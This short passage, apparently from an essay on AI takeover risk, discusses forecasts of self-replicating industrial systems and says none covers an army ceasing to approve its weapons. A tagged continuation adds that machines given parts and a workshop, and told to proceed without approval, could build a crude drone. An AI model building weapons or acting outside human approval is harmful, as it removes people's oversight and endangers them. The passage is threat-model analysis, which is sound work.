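Most of these steps depend on what people permit, so forecasts of physical production are no better than forecasts of AI research at predicting when they will happen. Binder estimates how fast growth would be once AI can do people's cognitive work. *Replicating Systems Concepts* reports that a workshop suggested 2040 for the first fully autonomous replicating system, but that system would mine asteroids and make things like solar power satellites. Neither forecast covers an army's decision to stop approving its weapons.

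Machine-built weapons are a concern even before a robot economy exists, because machines need only one well-equipped workshop, bought parts, and an owner who has instructed them to proceed without approval to build a single crude drone.
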